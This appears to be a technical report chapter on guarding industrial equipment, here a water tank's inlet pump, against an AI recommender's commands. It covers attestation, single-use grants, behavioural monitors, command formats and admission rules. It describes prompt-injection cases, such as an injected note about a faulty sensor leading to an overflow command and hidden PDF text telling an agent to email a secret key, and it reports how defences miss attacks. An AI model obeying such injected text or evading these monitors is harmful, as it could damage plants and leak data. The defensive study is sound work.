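A diode is enough for a model that only analyses or advises, because nothing has to return over the network. The tank's recommender sends commands automatically, so it needs one path inward. The NCSC and its partners want connections to start from inside the OT environment, so that the plant doesn't have to leave a port open to incoming connections. A mailbox in the DMZ makes this possible. The recommender leaves its proposal there, and the execution controller opens an outward connection to collect it. This doesn't make the proposal more trustworthy, because the connection still carries the model's output into the plant.

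### The April 2026 guidance on zero trust for OT

CISA wrote its zero-trust guidance with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, mainly for people who know zero trust from office networks. The agencies say that applying office controls wholesale to OT is neither reasonable nor feasible. The equipment runs continuously and stays in service for decades, many devices cannot check identities or keep useful logs, and a security measure that interrupts traffic can disturb the physical process. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords protects data in an office and only annoys the user, but locking out the tank's operator could leave nobody able to stop the pump.

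For this reason CISA calls emergency access non-negotiable. It suggests written procedures and, where needed, short-lived "break-glass" accounts that leave a detailed record. Operators must still be able to run the pump after the execution controller has failed, so the controller must be the only route for the model's output but not for the operators. A hand switch on the pump's panel meets this requirement, but an emergency password in a document that the model can search does not, because it could give the model another route.

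CISA also recommends dividing the plant more finely than by network zone. Control systems should be separate from safety systems, so that an intruder who takes over the PLC cannot also disable the equipment meant to shut the process down. Within a PLC, each data point, or tag, can have its own read and write permissions. The execution controller at the tank needs to read the measured level and flow, but the only tag it needs to write is the requested pump flow. It has no reason to write the high-level limit, so the PLC should reject that write even from the controller. Many older PLCs can't enforce such permissions, and for those CISA accepts protective layers around the device instead.

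Most OT networks use neither encryption nor authentication, and CISA puts authentication first. A digital signature lets the receiver verify who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, whereas encryption hides the content. An outsider gains little by learning that the pump is running at 18 m³/h, but could flood the cellar by changing 18 to 180. Encryption can also add delay, and CISA notes that an expired certificate need not halt operations if the messages remain readable. The execution controller can be stricter with the recommender and refuse any proposal whose certificate has expired, because the fallback controller keeps the pump running without the model. CISA does want encryption wherever data enters or leaves the control network.

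The guidance describes segmentation as one of the most effective controls in OT but warns that it can fail when used alone. Someone can bridge an air gap (the physical separation of two networks), misconfigure a virtual network, or write an access rule that allows too much traffic. A builder should therefore assume that a message on the recommender's conduit may not have come from the recommender, and have the execution controller verify the sender of every message.

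### An identity for the model

AI agents often run under the account of the person who started them. The agent then has all of that person's rights, and the log records its actions under that person's name. A *workload identity* belongs to a running program rather than a person. If the recommender has its own workload identity, an administrator can allow it only to propose pump flows, and can revoke its access without locking anyone out. The log also distinguishes its proposals from people's commands.

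*Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, counts the lack of a runtime identity among the reasons why organisations fail to apply zero-trust policies to AI. It also criticises the practice of signing a model once and never checking it again. Among the remedies it lists are binding the identity to a particular model and *attestation*, which provides cryptographic evidence of what software is running. For the tank, attestation could work like this:

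1. When engineers approve a model version, they compute a cryptographic hash of its parameters, its standing instructions and the software that runs it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes.
2. When the model starts, protected hardware in its host computes the hash of what has actually loaded and signs the result with a key that never leaves the hardware. The signature also covers a random number that the verifier has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
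3. The verifier compares the hash with the approved one. If they match, it issues the recommender a credential that lasts ten minutes.
4. The execution controller accepts proposals only with a valid credential, and the recommender must repeat the attestation to renew it.

If the supplier replaces the model overnight, the hashes no longer match, and the fallback controller takes over the pump within ten minutes. A plant that rents a model over the internet may be unable to check the hashes, because the hardware belongs to the supplier. Unless the supplier offers attestation, the plant has only the version name in each reply, which it can't verify.

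The recommender's credential lets it submit proposals, but only the execution controller holds the separate credential for the PLC. A thief who copied everything on the recommender's host could therefore submit proposals for up to ten minutes, and each would still have to pass the admission rules. Similarly, the gateway designed by He and Yu never forwards the agent's token to the target and obtains a separate credential for each command. CISA also advises against connecting the identity systems of the office and the plant. Intruders such as Volt Typhoon can steal account credentials from office networks, and shared accounts are one way to get from there into OT.

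When one agent works on behalf of another, an identity has to include the chain behind it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the permissions along the chain. Suppose an engineer may set flows, drain the tank and change limits, and delegates the first two permissions to a planning agent. The planning agent then calls the recommender, which may set flows and read notes:

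{set flow, drain, change limits} ∩ {set flow, drain} ∩ {set flow, read notes} = {set flow}

Adding another agent can only reduce the authority behind a request, so nobody gains authority by passing one along. This held in every trial of Tallam's reference implementation, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam argues for the architecture's general properties but does not formally prove them, and has not yet tested the whole system against a benchmark of live agents.

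### KedgeFlow's single-use grants

A command can still go wrong between approval and execution. He and Yu describe three such failures. An agent with permission to act on one target may substitute another, two processes may use the same permission at the same time, or an agent may repeat an action that already worked because the reply was lost.

KedgeFlow ties each permission to one exact command and lets the agent use it once. The yearly draining of the tank, which an operator must approve, would go as follows:

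1. The agent submits the exact command, with its action, target and parameters. After this, no field may change.
2. A trusted admission service checks the command against policy, using evidence that does not come from the agent, such as the operator's own approval.
3. If the command passes, a trusted issuer signs a *grant*. The grant names the command, the agent, the gateway that may accept it, an expiry time, and a single-use allowance that the issuer registers in a shared store.
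4. The agent presents the grant and the command to the gateway. The gateway verifies the signature and the agent's identity, and refuses if any detail differs.
5. The gateway marks the allowance as claimed. Checking and marking are one indivisible operation, so two requests can't both find it unclaimed.
6. Only now does the gateway obtain a credential for the target. It checks again that the policy still permits the command, then sends it.
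7. The gateway records the result. If no reply arrives, it records the outcome as unknown and the allowance remains spent.

At the tank, the execution controller would take the roles of both the admission service and the gateway. He and Yu prove two properties, each of which depends on stated assumptions:

- **Single use.** At most one attempt can claim an allowance. This assumes that issuing, replacing and claiming grants all update the same durable record in indivisible steps, that nobody can restore an earlier state of that record, and that every command to the target requires a successful claim.
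- **Authorized dispatch.** Every command that the gateway sends matches a grant from a trusted issuer, a successful claim, and a later authorization to send, in that order. This assumes that the issuer is trustworthy and independent of the agent, that the gateway knows who is calling, that nobody can forge a grant or find two messages with the same hash, that nobody can roll back the shared record, and that every path goes through these checks.

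Both properties hold even if an attacker controls the agent completely, but ordinary maintenance can break the assumptions they depend on. An administrator who restores last night's backup of the store makes every allowance the plant has used since then valid again. A forgotten route to the PLC removes the guarantee for any command sent over that route.

The properties also have limits. At most one claim does not guarantee exactly one effect, because a command may get lost after the claim. Two grants for the same purpose count as two permissions, so a recommender that twice proposed raising the flow by 20 m³/h could obtain a grant for each. A grant made at nine o'clock may no longer suit the plant at ten. KedgeFlow addresses this with a "guard", a condition that must still hold when the change happens. With the strongest kind of guard, the target checks the condition and makes the change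 in one step. A weaker kind checks just before sending and leaves a short gap, though a gap of one second matters little at the tank.

In He and Yu's tests, exactly 82 of 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 allowances succeeded. When 32 calls presented the same grant to the gateway at once, only one took effect. After a reply was lost, the gateway refused the second attempt. When they gave the system a deliberately lax policy, a harmful command obtained a valid grant and went through. The tests ran on one workstation, with a mock target and a script in place of a language model. The results support the logic of the single-use record but provide no evidence about a real plant or about recovery after a crash.

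The tank's 288 daily flow commands don't need separate grants. One execution controller checks each command and sends it immediately, so a sequence number and an expiry time are enough to stop an old command from being reused. Grants are worth their complexity when time or distance separates approval from action, as with the draining. With grants, however, no new command can go out while the shared store is unavailable.

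### A valid identity does not make an action correct

Suppose the recommender reads the injected claim in the maintenance notes that the level sensor reads half a metre too high, and proposes 180 m³/h at 3.80 m. The model's hash still matches the approved version, because prompt injection changes the model's input, not its parameters. The credential is fresh and the signature is genuine, so every identity check passes, as it would if the command came from an ordinary forecasting error. Only a rule that examines the command itself can stop the overflow.

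*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument for high-performance computing, where researchers are starting to run AI agents on shared clusters under their own accounts. In the threat it calls the "hijacked authorized agent", an attacker hides instructions in a data file, and an agent with valid credentials follows them. The agent passes authentication, and the file system lets it read whatever the user can read. It can then smuggle data out in the encrypted messages it sends to its own language model, a destination the network already permits.

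A check at the start of a session would miss this, because the agent may read the poisoned file an hour later. Tallam likewise evaluates each step and adds that steps that are harmless separately can be harmful in sequence. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send outside messages, yet a policy may forbid it to send a message after reading the file.

Li and colleagues propose "behavioral attestation" as a remedy. Their system, AEGIS, attests to what an agent does rather than which software it runs. Each agent receives a signed profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the agent's actions and sends signed evidence to a central verifier every second. If the agent goes outside its profile, AEGIS can slow it down, cut off its file access, or suspend or terminate its job.

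They tested four kinds of attack on a real machine. Three hid instructions in shared files, a shared temporary folder or a compromised tool, and in the fourth, two agents cooperated to move data out. AEGIS detected each kind in all three trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds. This delay mostly reflects the one-second reporting interval, because the attacks began halfway through it. On recorded versions of the same attacks, three conventional defences each caught two of the four, and another caught none.

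AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions. Those actions were not a random sample, but even if they had been, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, or some 20 alarms a day at the tank. Li and colleagues also built the attacks themselves. When they removed any one of four specialised checks, the attack it was meant to catch got through, and a profile that restricted only file paths caught none of the attacks. So the results show that AEGIS can enforce limits that someone has thought to write down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action the profile fails to cover does not count as a violation, and they recommend human review of the profiles where the stakes are high. They also assume that the kernel and the monitor are sound.

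AEGIS detects a violation after the first forbidden step and does not prevent that step. Detection may be soon enough for a process as slow as the tank, but a circuit breaker can open in less than a tenth of a second, so for a breaker the check has to come before the command.

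## Designing the commands the model can send

The execution controller can usefully check a command only if it can tell what the command would do, and that depends mostly on the format the recommender has to use. Suppose the only command at the tank sets the inlet pump to a whole number of cubic metres per hour from 0 to 180. That allows 181 possible commands. An engineer can test the controller on each one at every centimetre of water level from 0 to 4.00 m, which makes 72,581 cases, and compare every decision with the right answer. A 20-character line of free text has about 10³⁹ possible versions, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them. The format therefore limits what the controller can guarantee, however good its admission rules are.

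### Building the format

The builder starts with a closed list of actions, and the controller rejects any action not on it. For a research assistant, Bhattarai and Vu suggest a list that includes retrieving, reading and summarising documents, saving to memory, and sending email. The tank's list for automatic commands has one entry, which sets the flow of the inlet pump.

Each action has fields with a fixed type, unit and range. A value of 50 without a unit could mean 50 m³/h or 50 litres per second, which is 180 m³/h, so the unit belongs in the field's name. Absolute settings are also safer than adjustments. In tests by Hofmann and colleagues, adjustments led to missing minus signs and doubled increases. A field that holds the new flow needs no minus sign, and setting the pump to 120 m³/h twice has the same effect as setting it once.

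Each command should have exactly one valid written form, called its canonical encoding. A tank command always has the same fields in the same order, with no spaces or leading zeros. A single strict parser (the code that turns a message into values) reads the command and rejects any deviation instead of trying to correct it. If the rule checker and the PLC connection each parsed the message, they could get different values from it, and the controller would approve one flow and carry out another. To prevent this, the controller builds a new message for the PLC from the values it has checked and discards the original. Bhattarai and Vu count the parser as part of the trusted computing base, so it must be small enough to inspect.

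A sequence number protects against copied commands because the controller accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted. An expiry time protects against delayed commands, such as a flow chosen at 12:00 that sits in the mailbox until 13:00, when it no longer suits the demand. The controller should check expiry against its own clock and reject any command that expires more than, say, two minutes ahead, because a distant expiry time would allow long delays. Ordinary software on the recommender's host can add both fields, so the model doesn't have to generate them.

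Finally, the controller should pass no free text, addresses or code from the model to the equipment. The model names the inlet pump, and the controller looks up the PLC's address in its own configuration, so a hijacked model can't redirect a valid flow setting to another device. The model's reasons can go into a separate log for engineers. An injected sentence in that log could also influence another language model that later reads it.

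A valid command to set the pump to 120 m³/h, sent at noon, could look like this:

`{"seq":48213,"expires":"2026-10-05T12:02:00Z","action":"set_flow","pump":"inlet","flow_m3_per_h":120}`

The parser would reject each of the following:

1. `{"seq":48214,"expires":"2026-10-05T12:07:00Z","action":"set_flow","pump":"inlet","flow_m3_per_h":1800}`
 The flow is outside the range from 0 to 180, perhaps because of an extra zero. The parser doesn't reduce it to 180, because nobody knows which number the model intended.
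2. `{"seq":48214,"expires":"2026-10-05T12:07:00Z","action":"set_flow","pump":"inlet","flow_m3_per_h":60,"flow_m3_per_h":180}`
 The flow appears twice. Some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so a lenient system could check 60 and send 180.
3. `{"seq":48214,"expires":"2026-10-05T12:07:00Z","action":"set_flow","pump":"inlet","flow_m3_per_h":120,"note":"level sensor reads 0.5 m high"}`
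 The format has no field for notes. The flow itself is fine, but accepting unknown fields would open a channel for text that no rule examines.

A well-formed command can still be dangerous. The parser accepts a command for a flow of 180 m³/h at any water level, and only a rule that checks the machine state can reject it when the level is 3.80 m.

### Why a program is harder to check than a setting

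Suppose that instead of a flow setting, the model sent the PLC a program that runs the pump at 180 m³/h while the tank level is above 3.50 m and stops it otherwise. The model has reversed the comparison, so the pump would stay off while the tank emptied and run at full flow when it was nearly full. A range check would pass this program because every number in it is within its permitted range. Range checks work for a single setting because the setting is the whole instruction, but a program's effect also depends on future sensor readings and on how the equipment responds to the program's earlier outputs.

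An engineer would notice the error in a two-line program, but real programs can involve more than a hundred signals. No general automated checker can decide whether arbitrary control code is safe, either. This follows from the same reasoning Alan Turing used to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often model-written PLC programs work. They drew on 2,201 industrial project files and related documents to create 100 tasks, half about moving devices into position and half about handling workpieces. Each program controls a simulated plant in a closed loop. In every cycle, it reads the sensors and sets its outputs, and the simulated machines' response determines the next sensor readings. They varied conditions such as a gripper's closing time within the limits stated in the task, which gave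 473 cases. Their own reference programs completed all 473 without breaking a safety constraint, so the tasks were feasible.

Six language models each wrote three programs per task, without tools, feedback or a second attempt. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall success rate, at 63 percent. It completed 84 percent of both the easy and the medium cases, but only 25 percent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment.

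A preliminary check of each program's structure and declared inputs and outputs passed 1,393 of GPT-5.5's 1,419 cases. In 520 of those, or 37 percent, the program failed its task, violated a safety constraint, or did both. Violations occurred in 231 cases, including 16 where the program completed the task. Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program whose commands are all valid and in the right order. It tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, though still within its specification, the lift rises without the workpiece.

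More elaborate checking did not reliably help. Kim and colleagues adapted four published workflows that add planning, compilers or formal verification to GPT-5.5. The workflows completed 53 to 63 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent in a matching run without them. One program passed its formal checks but never released the workpiece it was holding, because it was waiting for a signal that the receiver already had the workpiece. The workflow had also generated the properties to be verified, and they contained the same misreading of the signal.

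The simulator's responses have not been compared with measurements from physical equipment, and newer models, or models that can test and revise their programs, may do much better. Even if fewer programs failed, a format check still couldn't identify the faulty ones. If a plant wants to use model-written control code, it can run the code on the recommender's side of the boundary and treat each output as a proposed command. The execution controller then has to check only the next flow, which it can do, rather than the whole program.

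### Separating reasoning from execution

A strict command format offers no protection if the software that runs the model can also act without using it. *Privilege separation* divides a program into parts with different permissions, so that an attacker who takes over the exposed part doesn't gain the powers of the rest. A well-known example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, whose design Provos, Friedl and Honeyman described in 2003. Fokou (2026) explains in *PARALLAX* that an unprivileged process in OpenSSH handles the network, where attacks are most likely, while a privileged monitor controls authentication. The two communicate only through a narrow channel.

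Fokou applies the same division to AI agents that work on a person's computer. In Parallax, the agent process contains the language model and the conversation. It can't access files or run commands, and its only network connections are to the model's provider and to a separate engine process. The engine validates the agent's proposals and carries out those that pass. Each time it starts, the agent process tries to write a file, read a known file, open a forbidden connection and inspect the engine. If any attempt succeeds, Parallax does not start. The execution controller at the tank could require a similar test from the recommender's host, in addition to the path tests that engineers run by hand.

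The engine's validator has four tiers, and an error in any of them blocks the action. Fokou tested it by injecting 280 harmful actions directly into the engine, as if an attacker already controlled the agent.

| Tier | How it decides | Test attacks it settled | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed rules about the type of action and its target | 43 | Under 1 ms |
| 1 | Patterns of known attacks and a small trained classifier, either of which can block | 163 | 1.9 s |
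| 2 | A separate language model that sees only the proposed action, with up to 100 calls a day by default | 73 | 2.1 s |
| 3 | A person, with refusal as the default after five minutes without an answer | 1 | Depends on the person |

In its default configuration, Parallax blocked 277 of the 280 attacks (98.9 percent) and refused none of the 50 legitimate actions. In its strictest configuration, it blocked all 280 attacks but also refused 18 of the 50 legitimate actions (36 percent). Most of these refusals came from the classifier, which its developer had trained on samples of injected text, not on agents' actions. The attack results probably overstate Parallax's protection somewhat, because Fokou's first tests revealed gaps, such as unprotected password files, and the published figures come from rules refined to close them. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about attacks that nobody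 had yet thought of.

Parallax has to rely on learned judges because its command format is so broad. An agent may propose any shell command, a line of text that the operating system executes. Fixed rules about the action and its target decided only 15 percent of the attacks, and a language model had to decide another 26 percent. The tank doesn't need a learned judge because it has a single numeric command. A learned judge may be the best option for a general assistant, but nobody can verify one completely, and a reference monitor must be completely verifiable.

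The broad format also means that an agent can still run programs it generates. The agent can save a script and then ask to run it, and Fokou acknowledges that the validator checks the command that starts the script but not the script's contents.

Trinity, the architecture that Bhattarai and Vu propose, keeps language models out of the decision and has three parts:

- *Action governance* consists of the closed list and the checker that allows or denies each action.
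- *Information-flow control* attaches a label such as "untrusted", "internal" or "confidential" to data and restricts where each kind may go.
- *Privilege separation* divides the agent into a planner, which reads documents and proposes actions, and a worker, which carries out approved actions but never reads the raw documents.

Suppose a PDF contains hidden text telling the agent to email a secret key to an attacker. The planner may propose the email, but the checker denies it because the key is labeled "confidential" and nobody has declassified it.

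Bhattarai and Vu have not evaluated Trinity. Their targets for a future test include no forbidden actions, less than 5 percent of legitimate actions blocked, and a drop of less than 10 percent in the agent's task success. Experience with a similar design suggests the last target will be hard to meet.

### Tracking which data may influence a command

The number 180 in a command could come from the measured level and a sound forecast, or from a sentence that an outsider slipped into the operators' notes, and the command would look the same either way. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the example of a web page that is safe to summarise but unsafe to use for choosing the recipient of an email.

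CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind in 2025, tracks this influence in software agents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to the tank, the steps would be:

1. A "privileged" language model reads only the operator's request, which it can trust. It writes a short program that reads the level, finds the expected demand in the notes, computes a flow and proposes it.
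2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs the notes, the interpreter passes them to a "quarantined" language model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a demand of 150 m³/h.
3. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits the label.
4. Before each action, a policy function examines the action, its parameters and their labels, then allows or denies it.

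An injected sentence could change the 150 to another number, but it couldn't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the notes. The policy deals with the remaining risk, for example by requiring an operator's approval for any flow that depends on the notes. The execution controller could apply such a policy itself if the interpreter added the sources to each command as another typed field. The interpreter would then be part of the trusted computing base, and the recommender must not be able to write that field.

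Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data they read. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a much larger drop in task completion when they reran CaMeL on the benchmark's banking tasks. They used 16 tasks, nine attacks on each, two language models and three repetitions.

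| CaMeL on the banking tasks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy checks off | 66.7% and 70.8%, depending on the model | 5 of 622 |
| Policy checks on | 37.5% with both models | 0 of 588 |

CaMeL's structure stopped more than 99 percent of the attacks even without policies. Garby and colleagues explain that in about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed an action that the task's program would never contain. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the agent's usefulness by almost half. Many banking tasks involve acting on a document, such as paying a bill, which strict policies forbid. The results cover only one of the benchmark's four suites, many of the attacked runs never finished, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own agent. The loss of usefulness also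 varies with the design and the tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest loss on AgentDojo for a related system called FIDES.

Their own agent, Randori, completed between 65 and 75 percent of the tasks with its checks always on, depending on the model, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Randori recovers usefulness through *endorsement*. Before the agent sees any outside data, the program it writes may approve a particular untrusted value for a particular purpose. At the tank, the builder could endorse only the expected demand from the notes. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking the source of data can't prevent such attacks, because the user has asked the agent to obey that source.

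Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. If a secret value causes the program to skip an assignment, CaMeL leaves the variable labelled as public, although its content now reveals something about the secret. Inserting an untrusted value into text also made CaMeL treat the value as trusted. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, whereas Garby and colleagues give a machine-checked one for the language in which they wrote Randori. A builder who relies on labels therefore also relies on the interpreter to maintain them correctly.

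CaMeL also needs precise tool descriptions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that each description had to specify the tool's output format, because the privileged model writes its program before seeing any results. Writing these specifications is a modest, one-time task, much like defining the fields of a command.

CaMeL restricts the language the model writes in, so software can analyse the program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with CaMeLoT, which translates the program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them. At the tank, it could reject any plan in which draining might begin before the reserve supply is ready. They tested it on policies drawn from AgentDojo and the work of security analysts, and report that it could check a broad class of them in advance. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan because it analyses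 paths through loops that could never occur. It also checks only the order of actions and the origin of their data, so it wouldn't detect a gripper that closes too slowly.

### When to add an action

A narrower format is easier to check, but it excludes some useful actions. The tank's model can't start a second pump or change how gradually the first one speeds up, even when that would be sensible. Bhattarai and Vu reply that every deployment limits its agent somehow, and that a list makes the limits explicit. Builders can add any legitimate action to the list, but not unrestricted execution. Bhattarai and Vu recommend starting with conservative policies and expanding them as testers find gaps.

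A record of what operators do by hand can show whether a new command is worth adding. If they change the pump's acceleration twice a year, a fixed setting in the controller is enough. If they change it every day in response to forecasts, the model might do it better. Before adding the command, the designers need to express the action in typed fields, identify its worst effect across the permitted range, and confirm that the controller can measure whatever its rules depend on. If they can't do all of this, the model can still recommend the action to an operator.

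They also have to recheck the existing commands, because a new action can make an old rule unsafe. Suppose the utility installs a second inlet pump that delivers up to 90 m³/h and lets the model start it. With both pumps at full flow, the level can rise by 0.45 m in five minutes instead of 0.30 m. At a level of 3.60 m, the old rule would still allow the first pump to run at 180 m³/h, because that pump alone would raise the level only to 3.90 m. With both pumps running, the level would reach 4.05 m and the tank would overflow.

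An action doesn't have to be available all the time. In Parallax, the agent loads only the groups of tools it needs for the current task, which reduces what an attacker can misuse. But the main agent chooses the groups itself, so a hijacked one could load more. It also chooses the groups for any subagents when it creates them, although the subagents can't add more later. At the tank, a person should make this choice, so the execution controller should accept the draining command only during a maintenance period that an operator has opened.

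## Writing the rules that admit or refuse a command

After the parser accepts a command, the execution controller applies its admission rules. The five main kinds set a fixed range, limit the rate of change, check the machine state, limit a total over time, and forecast the result. It makes sense to apply them in that order because a range check needs only the command, while a forecast needs measurements and a model of the equipment.

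### One command, five rules

Suppose the tank is at 3.80 m. The pump is running at 120 m³/h and has delivered 2,310 m³ over the past 24 hours. The recommender proposes 180 m³/h for the next five minutes.

| Kind of rule | Limit at the tank | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | Flow between 0 and 180 m³/h | 180 | Pass |
| Rate of change | Flow rises by at most 60 m³/h per command | 180 − 120 = 60 | Pass |
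| Interlock on machine state | Inlet valve open, access hatch closed | Both true | Pass |
| Cumulative limit | At most 2,400 m³ in any 24 hours | 2,310 + 15 = 2,325 | Pass |
| Forecast | Level stays below 4.00 m for five minutes | 3.80 + 0.30 = 4.10 | Refuse |

The execution controller refuses a command that fails even one rule, but refusing it doesn't make the tank safe. If the pump stayed at 120 m³/h, the level would rise 0.20 m in five minutes and reach the brim, so the fallback controller has to take over.

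The range rule catches gross errors. The parser already enforces the pump's own range, and engineers can narrow it, for example while a worn bearing awaits repair. But a value within range can still cause harm. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) describe a simulated chemical plant whose settings all have permitted ranges, and warn that keeping the settings within those ranges doesn't guarantee the plant will stay within safe limits afterwards.

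The rate rule protects the motor and pipes from sudden changes. At the tank, it should apply only to increases, because a limit on decreases could prevent the controller from stopping the pump in time. It also needs a minimum wait between commands. Otherwise, the recommender could raise the flow from 0 to 180 m³/h with three commands in one second.

The interlock depends on conditions that are either true or false. If the inlet valve is closed, the pump pushes against a blocked pipe, and if the hatch is open, someone may be inside the tank.

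A cumulative limit catches commands that are harmless individually but harmful in total. The 2,400 m³ could be the most water that the utility's licence lets it take from a river. Another limit could cover motor starts, since a model that alternated between 0 and 60 m³/h every five minutes would start the motor six times an hour. The controller should calculate these totals from measurements and store them where a restart won't reset them.

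For the tank, the forecast is a single line of arithmetic:

predicted level = 3.80 m + (0.05 m³/s × 300 s) / 50 m² = 4.10 m

The calculation assumes that nobody draws any water, which is the worst case for an overflow. A rule against running dry has to assume the highest demand the town could plausibly have. If both rules used average demand, they would fail on unusual days, when overflows and shortages are most likely.

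Real systems combine these rules in similar ways. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent that changes settings on an industrial air-handling plant. Its safety layer first checks that the agent may change this setting and that the value is in range. It then checks whether an operator has recently changed anything, so that the agent doesn't undo their work. Next, it enforces limits on step size, hourly change and cumulative change, along with a waiting time. After writing the value, the software reads it back to confirm that the plant accepted it.

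Software agents often need rules about the order of their actions as well. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a rule-based guard on agents that use software tools. The guard blocked 411 calls because they came at the wrong time. Most were attempts to act before checking a customer's identity or reading the relevant record.

### Where the rules come from

Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they go through a process step by step and ask what would happen if each quantity were higher, lower or absent. At the tank, "higher level" leads to the overflow forecast and "no flow" leads to the rule against running the pump dry. The equipment limits come from the pump and motor manuals, and other limits come from permits.

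Existing interlocks are another good source of rules. Taukoor and colleagues transcribed the rules for a filling station from the program already running on its PLC, including one that forbids running the pump while its door is unlocked. Such rules have the advantage of years of use, but whoever wrote them may have had a human operator in mind. No human operator would change a pump's flow 288 times a day, so an old program may well lack a limit on how often the motor starts.

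The people responsible for a hazard should sign the rule that controls it. At the tank, a process engineer could write the rule, a second engineer could check it against the hazard analysis, and the operations manager could approve it. Each rule should record its source and the reason for its limit, so that whoever later replaces the pump knows which numbers to revise. A language model can help draft the rules, but it shouldn't also write their tests, because it could repeat the same misreading in both. This happened in one of the workflows that Kim and colleagues tested.

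A safe command can still produce a poor result. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that operates a coating machine under the same interlocks as its human operators. The interlocks protect the machine but don't ensure that a recipe makes a good mirror, so the researchers judge the mirrors separately.

### Why the command text is not enough

Some proposed safety checks give a language model the text of a command and ask whether the command is safe. Taukoor and colleagues prove that no such check can always be right if the command's safety depends on the machine state.

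Suppose a command *c* has opposite correct verdicts in two states, as full flow does at 2.00 m (allow) and at 3.80 m (deny). A checker that uses only the command's text is a function *f*(*c*), so it gives the same verdict in both states and must be wrong in one of them. Randomizing the verdict doesn't help. If the checker allows the command with probability *q*, it is right in the first state with probability *q* and in the second with probability 1 − *q*. The expected number of correct verdicts is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 out of 2 for any *q*.

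The proof makes no assumption about the checker's size or training, so the same limit applies to a better model. Adding the plant's rules to the checker's input doesn't help, because the rules are the same in both states. The sender could include the state in the command, for example "the level is 2.00 m, so set the flow to 180 m³/h". The two inputs would then differ, but the checker would be relying on a claim from the component it is supposed to check. The checker can decide some cases from the text alone, such as a request for 1,800 m³/h.

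Taukoor and colleagues tested four openly available models on 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Both cases in a pair had the same command but required opposite answers. For example, "Open inlet valve for filling" is acceptable when the mixing tank is 50 percent full but not when it is 96 percent full. Each model judged every case five times, and its most frequent answer counted. A model received credit for a pair only if both answers were correct.

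| Model | Correct pairs from the command alone | With rules added | With rules and state added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

No model could reliably tell the cases apart without the state. The three isolated successes came from models whose answers to identical prompts varied. Three of the four models improved when given the state, but Llama 3.1 still denied nearly everything. When Taukoor and colleagues swapped the states within each pair, Mistral Small reversed both answers correctly in 14 of the 15 pairs, so it was responding to the values themselves.

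Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the problem. Given only the commands, Mistral Small denied all 50 cases in the wider test and was right on the 33 unsafe ones, while Mistral 7B allowed all 50 and was right on the 17 safe ones. The ranking would have reversed if most of the cases had been safe.

They also tried two models that flag harmful text. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose danger depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands.

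The experiment is a small diagnostic. Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands, chose the states and made up most of the rules. The values they supplied were complete and current, and no command reached any equipment. Larger models might make far better use of the state. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but the same rules had produced the answer key, so the program would have scored perfectly even if the rules were wrong for the real machines. These limits don't weaken the proof, which requires only one command that should be admitted in one state and refused in another.

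### ADMITBench and its gates

A model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong response. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes judging an industrial model by the action it recommends. The model fills in a structured record with the action, its diagnosis, the evidence it relied on, the checks it made, and how to reverse the action. Software then compares the record with a profile of the plant, using five gates that contain no language model.

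| Gate | Question | Example of a failure at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | It names a pump that doesn't exist |
| T1 | Does valid evidence support the action? | It relies on a note that the level sensor reads half a metre too high |
| T2 | Does it recognise the hazard? | It treats a tank at 3.80 m as short of water |
| T3 | Do authority and procedure permit the action? | It drains the tank without an operator's approval |
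| T4 | Are the physical consequences acceptable? | A simulation shows the level passing 4.00 m |

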